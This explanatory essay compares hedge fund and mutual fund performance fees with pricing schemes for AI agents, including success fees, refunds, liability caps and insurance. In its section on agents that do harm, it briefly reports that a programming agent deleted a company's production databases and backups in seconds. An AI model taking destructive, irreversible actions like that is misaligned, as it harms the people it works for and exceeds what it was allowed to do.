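In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 barred registered advisers from charging a share of a client's capital gains. According to the SEC staff's 1992 chapter, Congress thought these one-sided fees encouraged speculation because advisers had "everything to gain and little to lose". It based the ban on the nature of the fees rather than on evidence of abuse. The SEC staff also treat an adviser's usual charge as a performance fee if the adviser waives it unless the account makes a gain.

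The 1940 ban on performance fees did not cover advisers' contracts with investment companies, the legal category that includes mutual funds. The industry had argued that these fees tied managers' interests to those of investors and that disclosure was enough protection. In the late 1960s, the SEC gave Congress figures on 137 investment companies with performance fees. At 48, the adviser could earn a bonus but faced no penalty, and at another 45, the possible bonus was much larger than the possible penalty.

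Congress extended the ban on performance fees to investment companies, including mutual funds, in the *Investment Company Amendments Act of 1970*, but allowed fulcrum fees. A mutual fund may therefore pay its adviser a percentage of assets, but any adjustment for performance must lower the fee for poor results as much as it raises the fee for equally good ones. Congress also allowed fulcrum fees for certain other accounts of more than $1 million.

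In 1985, the SEC added an exemption for wealthy clients, who could agree to one-sided fees if they had $500,000 under the adviser's management or a net worth above $1 million. The adviser had to subtract losses from gains over at least a year. The SEC's *Order Approving Adjustment for Inflation of the Dollar Amount Tests* (2026) raised the thresholds to $1.4 million under management or $2.7 million in net worth, for contracts made from 29 June 2026. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Final Order Increasing Qualified Client Thresholds* lists further exemptions for clients who live outside the United States, certain large investors and some of the adviser's own staff. Such exemptions allow American hedge funds to charge a fifth of the profits.

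The SEC staff defended exemptions for sophisticated clients by arguing that such clients can judge the risks and negotiate for themselves. Many institutions preferred a low base fee with a bonus for good results, which the fulcrum rule did not allow. But Foster and Young's argument applies to wealthy investors too, since they are no better able to identify skill from a record of returns. Wealth helps only if it gets them access to the manager's positions and someone who can interpret them.

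The rule also covers only the fee the fund pays the advisory firm. According to *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, these fees are mostly a percentage of assets and rarely depend on performance, but firms often pay bonuses to the managers who choose the investments. A manager whose bonus depends on returns and cannot fall below zero holds an option much like a hedge fund manager's, even if the firm's fee is symmetric.

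## What incentive fees did for fund investors

Between 1995 and 2016, hedge fund investors agreed to pay an average of 19% of their profits in incentive fees but actually paid about half of their profits. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, estimate this from the records of 5,917 funds, most of which had stopped reporting by the end of the period. The funds earned $316.8 billion more than they would have at a short-term interest rate. Managers took $88.7 billion of that in management fees and $113.3 billion in incentive fees. Investors kept $114.9 billion, or 36 cents of each dollar.

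Incentive fees apply to what remains after the management fee is deducted, and that remainder was $228.2 billion. At 19% of that amount, investors would have paid about $43 billion in incentive fees, $70 billion less than they did.

In 2008, the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, and investors still paid $4.4 billion in incentive fees. By the end of that year, the funds' combined profits since 1995 had turned into a small loss, but managers had collected almost $52 billion in incentive fees over the same period.

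### How 19% became 50%

An investor in several funds can pay more than the stated incentive fee rate on the combined profit, even if every fund follows its contract. Suppose an investor puts $1,000 into each of two funds that charge 20% of profits, ignoring management fees, and have a high-water mark. One fund gains $200 and the other loses $100. The investor pays $40 on a combined profit of $100, an effective rate of 40%. If the investor could subtract the loss from the gain, the fee would be $20. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the higher fee gives a management firm a reason to run its strategies as separate funds.

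Investors also pay more when they leave a fund after a loss, because they give up the protection of the high-water mark. Suppose an investor puts $1,000 in a fund that charges 20% of gains, and the investment grows by $200 in the first year and shrinks by $150 in the second. The investor has paid a $40 fee. If they stay and the fund recovers the $150, they owe no further fee, and the $40 is 20% of their total gain of $200. If they move to another fund with the same fee and earn the $150 there, they pay another $30, which raises the effective rate to 35%.

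Many investors left funds that were 10% or more below their high-water mark, and these funds lost about 4% of their assets each quarter to net withdrawals. Leaving did not improve investors' returns on average, since funds did slightly better after net withdrawals than after net inflows.

Closing the fund has the same effect. In the example, if the manager closes the fund after the second year and an investor who would have stayed earns the $150 elsewhere, that investor also pays the extra $30. Each quarter, 7% to 9% of funds that were 10% or more below their mark dropped out of the databases, compared with 3% or less of funds above it. Managers may close such funds for other reasons too, such as a strategy that has stopped working.

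Ben-David and colleagues calculate how much each of these causes contributed.

| What the calculation includes | Incentive fees as a share of total profit |
|---|---|
| Only gains that investors did not lose again in the same fund | 19.1% |
| Also subtracting losses that funds never recovered | 34.5% |
| Also counting fees on gains that were gone when investors withdrew | 42.9% |
| Also counting fees on gains that were gone when funds closed | 48.3% |
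| Also counting fees on gains that were gone in funds still open in 2016 | 49.6% |

Investors who left, or whose funds closed, lost the right to about $50 billion in fee reductions on future gains. They could not have used all of those reductions by staying, because many of the funds would probably never have recovered.

Funds that lost money over their whole life still collected incentive fees of 0.79% of assets per year. Profitable funds collected almost as much, 0.74%, on gains they later lost, in addition to the fees their lifetime profits justified. These extra fees therefore worked much like a management fee and did not go mainly to the best managers.

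Private equity funds, which buy and later sell whole companies or other assets, also usually charge 20% of profits, and their investors paid an effective rate of only 21.8%. Ben-David and colleagues note that these funds traditionally settle the fee over a long period, so later losses reduce it. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that hedge funds let investors reclaim fees for about seven years and subtract losses in one of a firm's funds from gains in another.

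### How reliable the estimate is

Hedge funds usually report returns after fees, so Ben-David and colleagues had to estimate the returns before fees from the reported returns. They assumed that the investors who had been in a fund longest withdrew first, and that every fund with a high-water mark also had to beat a short-term interest rate before it could charge an incentive fee. Many funds had no such hurdle, so the second assumption probably makes the estimated fees too low.

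The result depends most on what happened to funds after they stopped reporting. In a 2026 study in *The Review of Corporate Finance Studies*, Ben-David and colleagues classified about 35% of these departures as failures and assumed that each failed fund then lost another 50%. If the failed funds lost nothing more, the effective rate falls to 37.0%. If they lost everything, it rises to 72.8%. Investors therefore paid nearly twice the contractual rate even on the mildest assumption, but the estimate that the effective rate was about one half is less certain.

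The effective rate is also high partly because profits were low. Incentive fees came to 1.93% of assets per year and profits to 3.89%. If the funds had earned another two percentage points per year and charged 19% on them, the effective rate would have been 39%.

In *Did Hedge Funds Steal Half Their Investors' Money?*, Brown (2025) objects more broadly to a similar estimate by the research firm LCH. Brown argues that the share of gains paid in fees means little on its own, and that investors should ask whether their returns after fees beat the market. If a manager could reliably earn money that nobody else could, even a fee of 99.9% would leave the investor better off.

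This is a fair objection to treating the 50% as proof that investors lost out. Ben-David and colleagues compare hedge funds with a short-term interest rate and do not adjust for risk, so their figures cannot show whether investors would have done better in an index fund. But an investor who expects to pay 20% and ends up paying 50% has still misjudged the price. Brown roughly estimates an effective incentive fee of about 30% of excess profits for 20 of the most successful funds and 75% for the rest.

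### Whether the fees improved performance

Incentive fees could be worth a high price if they led managers to earn more for investors. Funds that charge them may do better because the fee makes managers work harder, or because good managers prefer contracts that reward good results. New investors benefit in both cases, but adding an incentive fee to an existing manager's contract helps only if it changes what that manager does.

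The best-known evidence in favour of incentive fees comes from American mutual funds, whose incentive fees must be symmetric. In *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (2001) studied all the funds they could find with such fees, from 40 in 1990 to 108 in 1999. They compared each with four randomly chosen funds of the same type that had no incentive fee. After adjustment for risk, the funds with incentive fees outperformed the others by 0.084% per month, or about 1% per year. Just over half of this came from better investment choices and the rest from lower expenses.

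Investors paid almost nothing extra for these results, because bonuses and penalties nearly cancelled out. The average incentive fee was slightly negative. The managers chose good investments but took less market risk than their benchmarks, which offset most of the gain from those choices in a rising market. In the version they published in 2003, Elton and colleagues conclude that the funds were attractive to investors, although they took more risk than funds without incentive fees.

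The study cannot show that the incentive fee caused the better results, because the funds chose their own contracts. Elton and colleagues also found that funds with steeper fee schedules did not earn larger incentive fees relative to their assets. Those fees should have been larger if stronger incentives produced better work, which suggests that the fee may not have been the cause.

Nearly all hedge funds charge incentive fees, so researchers have to compare funds with stronger and weaker incentives. *Role of managerial incentives and discretion in hedge fund performance* (Agarwal, Daniel and Naik, 2009) measures the strength of the incentive by how much the manager's fee grows when the fund's value rises. Two funds that both charge 20% can differ greatly on this measure. A manager at the high-water mark receives a fifth of the next gain, while a manager 40% below it can expect almost nothing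 from a small gain.

Agarwal and colleagues found that funds did better when this incentive was stronger, when managers had more of their own money in the fund, and when the contract included a high-water mark. The fee percentage alone did not explain performance, so an investor who raises the fee from 20% to 30% has little reason to expect better performance.

Part of this pattern may also reflect skill. Good managers are more likely to be near their high-water mark and to have built up a large stake in their own fund, so they would have strong incentives even if those incentives did not improve returns.

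Good results also attract new investors and raise future fees, which gives managers a reason to perform well apart from the incentive fee. *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers* (Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach, 2016) estimates that for the average hedge fund, this indirect reward is at least 1.4 times as large as the direct reward from incentive fees and the manager's own stake. The prospect of renewal gives an AI provider on a flat fee a similar incentive.

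European funds allow a better test of whether the fee itself helps, because some managers run one fund with a performance fee and another without. Servaes and Sigurdsson (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Performance Fees in Mutual Funds*, studied equity funds sold in Europe from 2001 to 2011, about 7% of which charged a performance fee. Funds with the fee earned investors about 0.5% less per year than funds without one, after costs and an adjustment for risk. The gap was still at least 0.5% between funds run by the same manager in the same year, so less able managers cannot explain it.

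More than half of the gap came from higher expenses, including the performance fee itself. The worst results were concentrated in funds with no market benchmark or one that was easy to beat. For example, a fund that invests in shares and charges for any return above zero collects a fee whenever the whole market rises. Some funds also changed their terms after a bad period to make the fee easier to earn. Servaes and Sigurdsson conclude that funds often used performance fees to charge investors more, but do not recommend a ban.

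Other studies reached different conclusions. Performance fees were associated with better results in Spanish funds and Israeli pension funds, but made no measurable difference in Italy. The details of the contract, especially the benchmark, may matter more than whether it includes a performance fee.

### Whether the fees increased risk

Fund managers sometimes gamble when they are behind, even without a performance fee. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks studied 334 growth-oriented American mutual funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility more in the following months than funds that were ahead. Most mutual funds charge only a percentage of assets, but the best performers attract the most new money, so a manager who is already behind has little to lose from a risky bet.

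Elton and colleagues found a similar pattern in funds with symmetric fees. They looked at stock funds that calculated the fee over three years, and they ranked the funds after two. In the third year, the worst fifth raised their risk relative to the benchmark almost one and a half times as much as the average fund did, while the best fifth raised it less than a seventh as much. Symmetric fees can still encourage trailing funds to take more risk because every fund capped its penalty.

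Servaes and Sigurdsson found no general rise in risk among European funds that were losing at mid-year. They also describe a study by Joseph Golec and Laura Starks (2004) of 35 American funds that had to give up one-sided fees after Congress changed the law. Those funds reduced their risk but lost assets and shareholders. The change in their risk is stronger evidence that the fee influenced behaviour, because the funds did not choose to change the fee, though the sample is small.

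*Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers* (Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino, 2026) suggests why the results differ. It uses European data from 2001 to 2010 on 1,573 funds with performance fees. Among funds that had to beat a market benchmark, managers with stronger immediate incentives later moved further from that benchmark. The effect was about 13 times as large for managers with little future fee income at stake as for those with a lot. The extra risk did not reliably raise or lower returns.

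A provider that expects to keep a customer for years may likewise be less tempted to gamble for this month's fee than one that expects to lose the customer soon.

### Losses and success fees

A success fee is also one-sided, but whether this raises the effective fee depends on how much the user loses when tasks fail. In the $20 example, a failed task causes no loss to subtract from the gains, so a $5 fee always takes a quarter of the value.

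Suppose instead that each failure also causes $20 of damage, because someone has to correct a wrong answer or calm an angry customer. The table shows what happens on average over 100 tasks.

| | Careful runs | Cheap runs |
|---|---|---|
| Value of successes | $1,800 | $1,200 |
| Damage from failures | $200 | $800 |
| Net value | $1,600 | $400 |
| Success fees at $5 | $450 | $300 |
| Fees as a share of net value | 28% | 75% |
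| User's gain after fees | $1,150 | $100 |

The effective rate is close to the agreed 25% when the agent works well and three times as high when it works badly. A user who looks only at the price per success would miss this, much as hedge fund investors could miss the cost of losses in their other funds.

Percentage fees are even more like the hedge fund case. Suppose a purchasing agent's provider takes 20% of the savings on each contract. The agent saves the company $100,000 on packaging but accepts a freight contract that costs $60,000 more than the old one. The provider collects $20,000, half of the company's net saving of $40,000. If the fee were 20% of the net saving, the provider would collect $8,000.

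### How quickly luck averages out

Users of AI agents do have one large advantage over fund investors, because they can often tell good work from luck much sooner. A common rule of thumb is that a difference should be at least two standard errors from zero before anyone treats it as real. If single results have a standard deviation of σ and the true difference is *d*, the number of independent results needed is about

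*n* = (2σ / *d*)².

Suppose a fund manager beats the market by an average of 2% per year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 15%. The investor needs (2 × 15/2)² = 225 years of returns for that average to be two standard errors above zero. For the $20 agent, the result of a single cheap run has a standard deviation of about 49 percentage points, and the difference between careful and cheap runs is 30 points, so the user needs about 11 tasks to meet the same threshold.

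The figure of 11 assumes the user already knows that careful runs succeed 90% of the time. Comparing two providers whose success rates are unknown takes about 15 tasks for each. With the minimum number of results, a real difference passes the test only about half the time, so a user who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs roughly twice as many. An investor who wants the same chance also needs roughly twice as many results, which would take about 450 years.

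Checking the fund's returns every day does not shorten the wait. Each daily return contains only a tiny part of the 2% advantage and a much larger amount of noise, so the investor still needs 225 years of them. A closer benchmark does shorten the wait. If the manager's results differ from it by a standard deviation of only 5% per year, 25 years are enough.

A shop with a hundred support conversations a day can collect 11 results in a morning if it can tell which conversations succeeded. Luck has little effect on what the shop pays over that many conversations, whereas a hedge fund investor can pay large fees on the gains from a few lucky years and then lose those gains.

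### When many tasks are not enough

A long record of successes is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a purchasing agent saves $10 on every order but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake that costs $200,000. The mistake costs an average of $20 per order, twice what the agent saves. But a user who places 1,000 orders has a 90% chance of never seeing the mistake, and would need to place about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Meanwhile, the provider collects a fee for almost every order.

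The provider is likely to discover the danger before its customers do. With 100 such customers, it would see about ten of these mistakes, while most customers would see none. A fund manager who sells insurance against rare events has a similar advantage over investors who see only the returns.

Delayed results also make an agent's work hard to judge. An agent might draft 500 contracts a year, but if a badly written clause causes trouble only after three years, the user has no useful evidence until then. By that time, the provider has collected its fees and probably replaced the model, so the evidence may be of little use in judging the current agent.

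Tasks also provide less information when they succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two results is ρ, then *n* tasks are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million tasks are worth fewer than 10 independent ones, so the user never reaches the 11 needed to tell careful runs from cheap ones. This could happen if most questions concern the same new product and the agent has either understood its manual or not. A user can reduce the problem by testing the agent on many kinds of task and over a longer period.

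A user whose AI agent invests their money has the same problem as a fund investor, because market noise makes it hard to tell skill from luck. If the agent had an advantage of 2% per year and a standard deviation of 15%, it would still take 225 years to tell them apart. The user could find out sooner if the agent made many small, unrelated trades. With the same advantage and a standard deviation of only 2% in its yearly results, four years would be enough.

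A provider can start many investment agents at little cost and advertise only the winners. Suppose it starts 100 agents with no skill, whose annual returns vary independently around the market's with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. On average, the best agent will beat the market by about 38 percentage points in its first year.

Hedge fund records show how misleading such a selection can be. Funds often start reporting to a database after a good period and add their earlier results when they join. In the data used by Ben-David and colleagues, these earlier results averaged 2.47% per quarter above a short-term interest rate, compared with 0.97% after the funds started reporting.

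The provider could also keep the winners' fees and still profit from the losing agents' clients. If each of the 100 agents manages $10,000 and the provider takes 20% of any gain over the market, it can expect to collect about $12,000 in the first year, even though the clients as a group have gained nothing over the market. It could then close the agents that lost money and start new ones, which could charge fees without first recovering the old losses. An investor considering one of these agents would need to see the results of every agent the provider has started, including those it has closed.

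## Mixed fees, refunds and guarantees

Each type of fee has a problem when used alone. A flat fee encourages the provider to spend too little on each run, while a usage-based fee encourages it to run the agent more than the task needs. A $5 success fee gets careful work from the $20 agent, but it pays the provider $2.50 more than its costs on every task. The provider also loses no more when the agent does harm than when it merely fails to help. Many sellers therefore combine fees or add a cap, a refund or a guarantee. Some of these terms change how carefully the provider works, while others only change who bears a cost.

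### Charging the provider for failure

The provider's surplus disappears if it has to pay for its failures. Suppose the user pays $2.50 for each success and the provider pays the user $2.50 for each failure.

| Run | Average net fee | Cost to the provider | Provider's profit | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 | $11.50 |
| Careful | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0 | $16.00 |
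| Excessive | $2.05 | $6.00 | −$3.95 | $16.15 |

The provider now breaks even on both the careful run and the cheap one, so the user keeps the full joint gain of $16 instead of $13.50. If both payments rise by one cent, the provider earns 0.8 cents from a careful run and 0.2 cents from a cheap one, so it has a reason to choose the careful run.

Smaller penalties help too, as long as a success is still worth $5 more to the provider than a failure. If the provider owes $1 for a failure, the success fee can fall to $4, and the user gains $14.50. Each extra dollar of penalty saves the user a dollar per task, up to a penalty of $2.50.

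Mutual funds use symmetric fees, but sellers of AI agents rarely do. One reason is limited liability. A bad update that cut the success rate to 30% on 10,000 careful runs would cost the provider $5,000 under the success fee and $30,000 under the symmetric contract. A young company might be unable to pay, and a penalty it cannot pay does not make it more careful.

The provider would also turn away more hard tasks under the symmetric contract. If a careful run costs $2 and succeeds half the time, the provider earns 50 cents on average under the $5 success fee but loses $2 under the symmetric contract, so it would refuse the task even though the joint gain is $8.

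Users could exploit the penalty by submitting tasks that are bound to fail. An impossible task earns the user nothing under a success fee but $2.50 under the symmetric contract, and a program could submit thousands of them. With genuine tasks, success leaves the user $15 better off than failure under both contracts, so they have the same reason to cooperate.

The two sides may also disagree about who caused a failure. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) describes how a business might blame the developer, who replies that the business configured the agent wrongly or gave it too much access. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) adds that without proper technical logs, it is often impossible to tell a model error from a setup mistake. A provider has more reason to dispute the cause if it owes a penalty as well as losing its success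 fee than if it only loses the fee.

### Base fees, caps and fixed prices

Sellers more often use terms that limit their own losses.

| Terms | What the user pays | Who bears the extra cost of a hard task | Who bears the cost of a failed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base fee plus success fee | A fixed sum, plus a payment per success | Provider | Both: the user has paid the base fee, the provider the computation |
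| Usage fee with a cap | Metered work, up to a maximum | User up to the cap | User up to the cap |
| Fixed price per task | The same sum for every task | Provider | User |
| Refund | A price that the provider returns after a failure | Provider | Provider |
| Clawback | A fee that the provider returns if a failure appears later | Provider | Provider, if the user notices in time |
| Performance guarantee | The usual fee, minus compensation if results fall below a promised level | Depends on the usual fee | Depends on the usual fee, but the provider compensates the user below the promised level |

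Under all of these terms, the user also bears the damage from a harmful action, unless another clause makes the provider liable.

A base fee can't replace part of the success fee without removing the provider's incentive to choose careful runs. If the user pays $1 per task plus $4 per success, careful runs would cost the user $4.60 on average, slightly more than under a $5 success fee alone. But the provider chooses cheap runs, because they earn it $2.90 and careful runs earn it $2.60. Adding a base fee to the full $5 preserves the incentive but increases the provider's surplus. A base fee is mainly useful for covering setup and giving the provider some income before anyone knows how often the agent will succeed.

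A cap protects the user from an unexpectedly large bill. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) mentions a company that budgeted $0.10 per run for a workflow and saw the cost pass $1.50 as its agents retried and corrected themselves.

The effect of a cap depends on what happens when the agent reaches it. Suppose the provider of the $20 agent charges its cost plus 50%, with a cap of $4, and a hard task needs $5 of computation. If the agent stops at the cap, it has used $2.67 of computation, and the user has paid $4 for unfinished work. If the provider has to finish at its own expense, it loses $1, so it has a reason to cut the work short. On ordinary tasks, the provider can still add needless work until the bill rises from $3 to $4. A cap also doesn't encourage effort that the meter doesn't record. Sreenivas and Larson cite an argument by Bu and Ma that billing by the token gives too little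 reward for such hidden effort.

A fixed price per task makes each bill predictable but, like any flat fee, rewards the provider for spending less on the task. The consulting firm Bain distinguishes payment for an output, such as a recommended sales lead, from payment for an outcome, such as a qualified lead. Customers who pay for outputs bear the risk of poor quality, which many seem willing to accept. Rike and Buchanan report that Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, says the vast majority of its customers choose to pay per conversation rather than per resolution.

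### Refunds and clawbacks

A full refund after each failure turns a fixed price into a success fee, because the provider keeps the money only if the task succeeds. For the $20 agent, the refund has to be at least $5 to make careful runs worthwhile, whatever the price. Refunding half of a $10 price is therefore enough, but refunding half of a $6 price is not. If users claim only 60% of the refunds they are owed, the minimum refund rises to $8.33.

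Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) gives new customers their money back if they are dissatisfied with Fin, the company's customer-service agent, within 90 days. They must first use it in at least 250 paid conversations. The refund covers only what they spent on Fin, up to $1 million, and each customer can receive it once. Intercom promises "no questions asked", but it can reject requests it considers to be in bad faith and can withdraw the offer at any time. After the 90 days, fees are non-refundable.

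This refund depends on the shop's overall satisfaction, so it can correct for conversations that Fin wrongly counted as resolved. But a shop has to cancel its subscription to get the money, and few would do that over a handful of bad answers. The refund therefore encourages the company to avoid seriously disappointing a shop in the first three months, but gives it little reason to take care with any single conversation.

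A clawback is the return of a fee the user has already paid. Fin does this on a small scale when it deducts a charge because a customer comes back in a later billing period. Clawbacks are useful when failures take time to appear. Suppose half of the $20 agent's failures come to light a month after delivery. If the user pays on delivery and cannot recover the fee, those failures count as successes, and the minimum fee doubles to $10, as it did with recording errors. If the agent has to return the fee for every late failure, the minimum falls back to $5. If the agent expects to return only 80% of those fees, because some users miss the deadline, the minimum is $5.56.

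The user could instead hold back payment until the deadline has passed. This avoids having to recover money from a provider that may have closed, but the provider has to finance the computation in the meantime. Rike and Buchanan advise sellers to count successes only after the period for reversing charges has ended, and to track the share of charges they refund.

### Performance guarantees

A performance guarantee is a promise to compensate the user if results fall below a stated level. Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* offers $1 million to customers who do not reach a 65% resolution rate. To qualify, a customer must have more than 250,000 conversations a month, be in North America or Europe, and apply. At a 65% resolution rate and $0.99 per resolution, a customer of the minimum size would pay about $161,000 a month, so the compensation equals roughly six months of fees.

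A customer whose agent failed early could therefore receive more than it had paid, unlike with a refund. But the company says Fin's average resolution rate is 76%, so the guarantee makes little difference to a typical customer and matters most near the threshold. For a customer of the minimum size, raising the rate from 64.5% to 65.5% brings the company about $2,500 more in fees per month and saves it $1 million. If the guarantee uses Fin's ordinary definition of a resolution, the company could raise the rate by solving more problems or by getting more dissatisfied users to leave without asking for more help.

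Guarantees can also help users choose between providers. A penalty of $2.50 per failure costs a provider an average of 25 cents per task if it uses careful runs and $1 if it uses cheap ones. The careful provider can therefore offer the guarantee for a smaller increase in price.

### When the agent does harm

A zero fee penalizes a provider whose agent failed to help, but the penalty is small compared with the loss when the agent does damage. In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, the most recent surviving copy was three months old. Waiving the fee for that task would have offset almost none of the loss.

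The purchasing agent discussed earlier has a 1 in 10,000 chance per order of making a $200,000 mistake. A check that prevented this mistake and cost the provider $1 per order would save the user an average of $20 per order. But if a mistake costs the provider only its $2 fee for the order, the check would save the provider an average of only 0.02 cents per order. The provider has a financial reason to pay for the check only if each mistake costs it at least $10,000.

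Liability clauses often keep the cost below that. Common Paper, a contract negotiation platform, says the common market term is a general cap equal to the fees, although some contracts set a higher cap, or none, for particular promises. Under that general cap, a user who places 1,000 orders a year at $2 each could recover at most $2,000. The check would save the provider 20 cents per order but cost it $1.

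Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI vendors' contracts with those of online software companies in general, using data from TermScout, which certifies contracts.

| Term | AI vendors | Online software in general |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Limits the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |

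These figures cover AI vendors of all kinds, not just those that sell agents. Most software companies limit their liability, but the main difference is that AI vendors are much less likely to commit to a standard of performance.

The user may also have to compensate others. Rosanes reports that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, because the airline was responsible for the information on its website. The law firm Honigman says that courts and regulators increasingly hold businesses responsible for failures of the AI systems they use. A vendor may have promised to cover such claims, but Honigman questions what that promise is worth if the vendor has no insurance to back it.

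Some providers accept liability for damage. Riskified, which screens online orders for fraud, takes a percentage of the orders it approves and covers the shop's loss if a payment is later reversed, according to Bain. Such a guarantee can make a provider too cautious. Suppose it earns 1% of a $200 order and repays the full $200 if the order is fraudulent. It will approve the order only if the risk of fraud is below 1%, but a shop that paid $160 for the goods would gain on average from approving the order at any risk below 20%. The shop could correct for this by requiring the provider to approve a minimum share of orders.

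### Insurance for AI agents

A provider or a user can pay an insurer to take on part of the risk. Armilla, which sells policies backed by underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market, launched one for AI liability in April 2025. In January 2026, it announced that it had raised the limit to $25 million per organisation (Armilla, 2026). According to Armilla, the policy covers claims over agents' incorrect decisions and failures to pass a case to a person, with a limit of $5 million per model.

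When the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it combined insurance with a safety standard and audits in which testers try to make the agent fail. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes a policy that covers the voice-software company ElevenLabs for data leaks and financial losses caused by invented statements.

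From 1 January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will sell a policy to American businesses that use agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists losses the policy may cover, including money an agent wrongly paid out, the correction of inaccurate output, and third-party claims. It may also cover usage charges that an agent runs up in a loop, including when a spending limit fails.

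Trout and colleagues put the highest limits for separate AI policies at $50 million, and say the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. Ordinary policies are covering less AI risk. Since January 2026, a standard American form has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Assured (2026) cites a report that QBE and Beazley have introduced lower limits for some AI-related losses within their cyber policies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) adds that some insurers may not treat a costly decision as a cyber event if the agent was working as designed.

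Armilla warns that technology firms' ordinary professional insurance may exclude liability they take on by contract, which could leave a seller's guarantees uninsured. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the business market and one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. That exclusion would leave a seller that rents its model uninsured against the failure most likely to bankrupt it.

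Whether insurance makes a provider more careful depends on the policy and on how careful the provider was before. Suppose the purchasing agent's provider is fully liable for the $200,000 mistake and can afford to pay. Without insurance, it buys the $1 check. With full cover at a fixed premium, it has no financial reason to. The insurer can restore the incentive in two ways:

- If it can verify the check, it can lower the premium by up to $20 per order for providers that use it.
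- If it cannot, it can leave the provider to pay the first $10,000 or more of each loss.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance can make a firm take more care than it would without insurance if the firm is too poor to pay for the damage it might cause. Such a firm ignores any loss beyond its own assets, but a premium that reflects the risk makes it pay for that loss in advance. The firm has little reason to buy the insurance voluntarily, so somebody has to require it. Trout has governments in mind, but a large user could also make insurance a condition of the contract.

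Trout expects a weaker effect when the victims are the firm's own customers, because competition and reputation already influence how safe the product is. Insurers also put more work into reducing losses at large companies than at small ones, and have sometimes helped clients avoid lawsuits rather than accidents. Trout is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and works for AIUC, which sells both insurance and certification.

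Insurers of AI agents have few past claims on which to base premiums, so premiums may not yet reflect how careful a provider is. Trout and colleagues propose basing them on performance test results instead. A start-up called Harbor plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that can block actions need not rely only on the provider's incentives. But if only the user has insurance, the policy compensates the user without giving the provider any reason to be careful.

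### How common each fee is

The best recent figures come from firms with an interest in the market. ICONIQ, which invests in technology companies, surveyed more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. Bain looked at software companies introducing charges for AI, but its brief gives no sample size. The newsletter Growth Unhinged (2026) surveyed more than 230 software companies in April and May 2026. Metronome, which sells billing software, sponsored that survey.

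| Survey | Form of payment | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|
| ICONIQ | Subscription | 57% |
| | Usage-based | 42%, up from 35% six months earlier |
| | Outcome-based | 23%, up from 18% |
| Growth Unhinged | Mixed | 37%, up from 25% a year earlier |
| Bain | By effort, such as tokens or credits | About 35% |
| | By output | About 55% |
| | By outcome | About 10% |

The subscription figure comes from a summary of ICONIQ's results by SaaStr, a publication for software founders. ICONIQ's shares add up to more than 100% because companies use 1.7 forms of payment on average. This probably explains part of why its figure for outcome-based pricing is 23% and Bain's is 10%, since ICONIQ's can include companies that offer such pricing to only a few customers. Bain also defines an outcome more strictly. In another estimate, which Rike and Buchanan attribute to the research firm Gartner, 13% of sellers'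 service agreements use outcome-based pricing.

Bain finds that outcome-based pricing has become established only in customer support, where both sides can see that a conversation was resolved and that the agent resolved it. It also reports that about four in five sellers introducing AI charges use prepaid capacity, where the customer buys a fixed amount of use and gets no refund for any left unused. Much of what sellers call usage-based pricing therefore works like a subscription with a limit.

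### Why sellers mix fees

Sellers seem to mix fees mainly to cover their costs and keep bills predictable. In a Growth Unhinged survey, 54% of companies chose their own costs and margins as a factor that determined their AI prices, more than chose any other factor, while 30% chose the productivity gains for customers. Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook* recommends a subscription with usage-based or outcome-based tiers to founders who are unsure what to charge. Bessemer, which invests in AI companies, points out that a seller paid only for outcomes has to absorb every variation in cost.

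Buyers want predictable bills. S&P Global's *Pricing the agentic enterprise* (2026) finds businesses very reluctant to sign open-ended token-based contracts, because an agent could use large amounts of computation unnoticed. Blue Yonder, which sells supply-chain software, includes a basic allowance of "queries" and "briefs" in its package and charges credits for more. Activant Capital cites a survey by the investment bank Piper Sandler in which only 16% of large businesses preferred purely usage-based pricing and 7% outcome-based pricing.

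A customer may prefer not to pay for each success, even when the agent works well. SaaStr describes a company, from an earlier ICONIQ survey, whose product handled 1.6 million calls a month, cut the average call from 15 minutes to four or five, and tripled customer satisfaction. At that volume, paying by outcome would have cost the customer more, so the two sides agreed on a mostly subscription-based contract.

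## When sellers and advertisers pay the provider

Many purchasing agents cost the user little or nothing because sellers and advertisers pay the provider. Even a well-designed user fee achieves little if a seller offers the provider more for a different choice.

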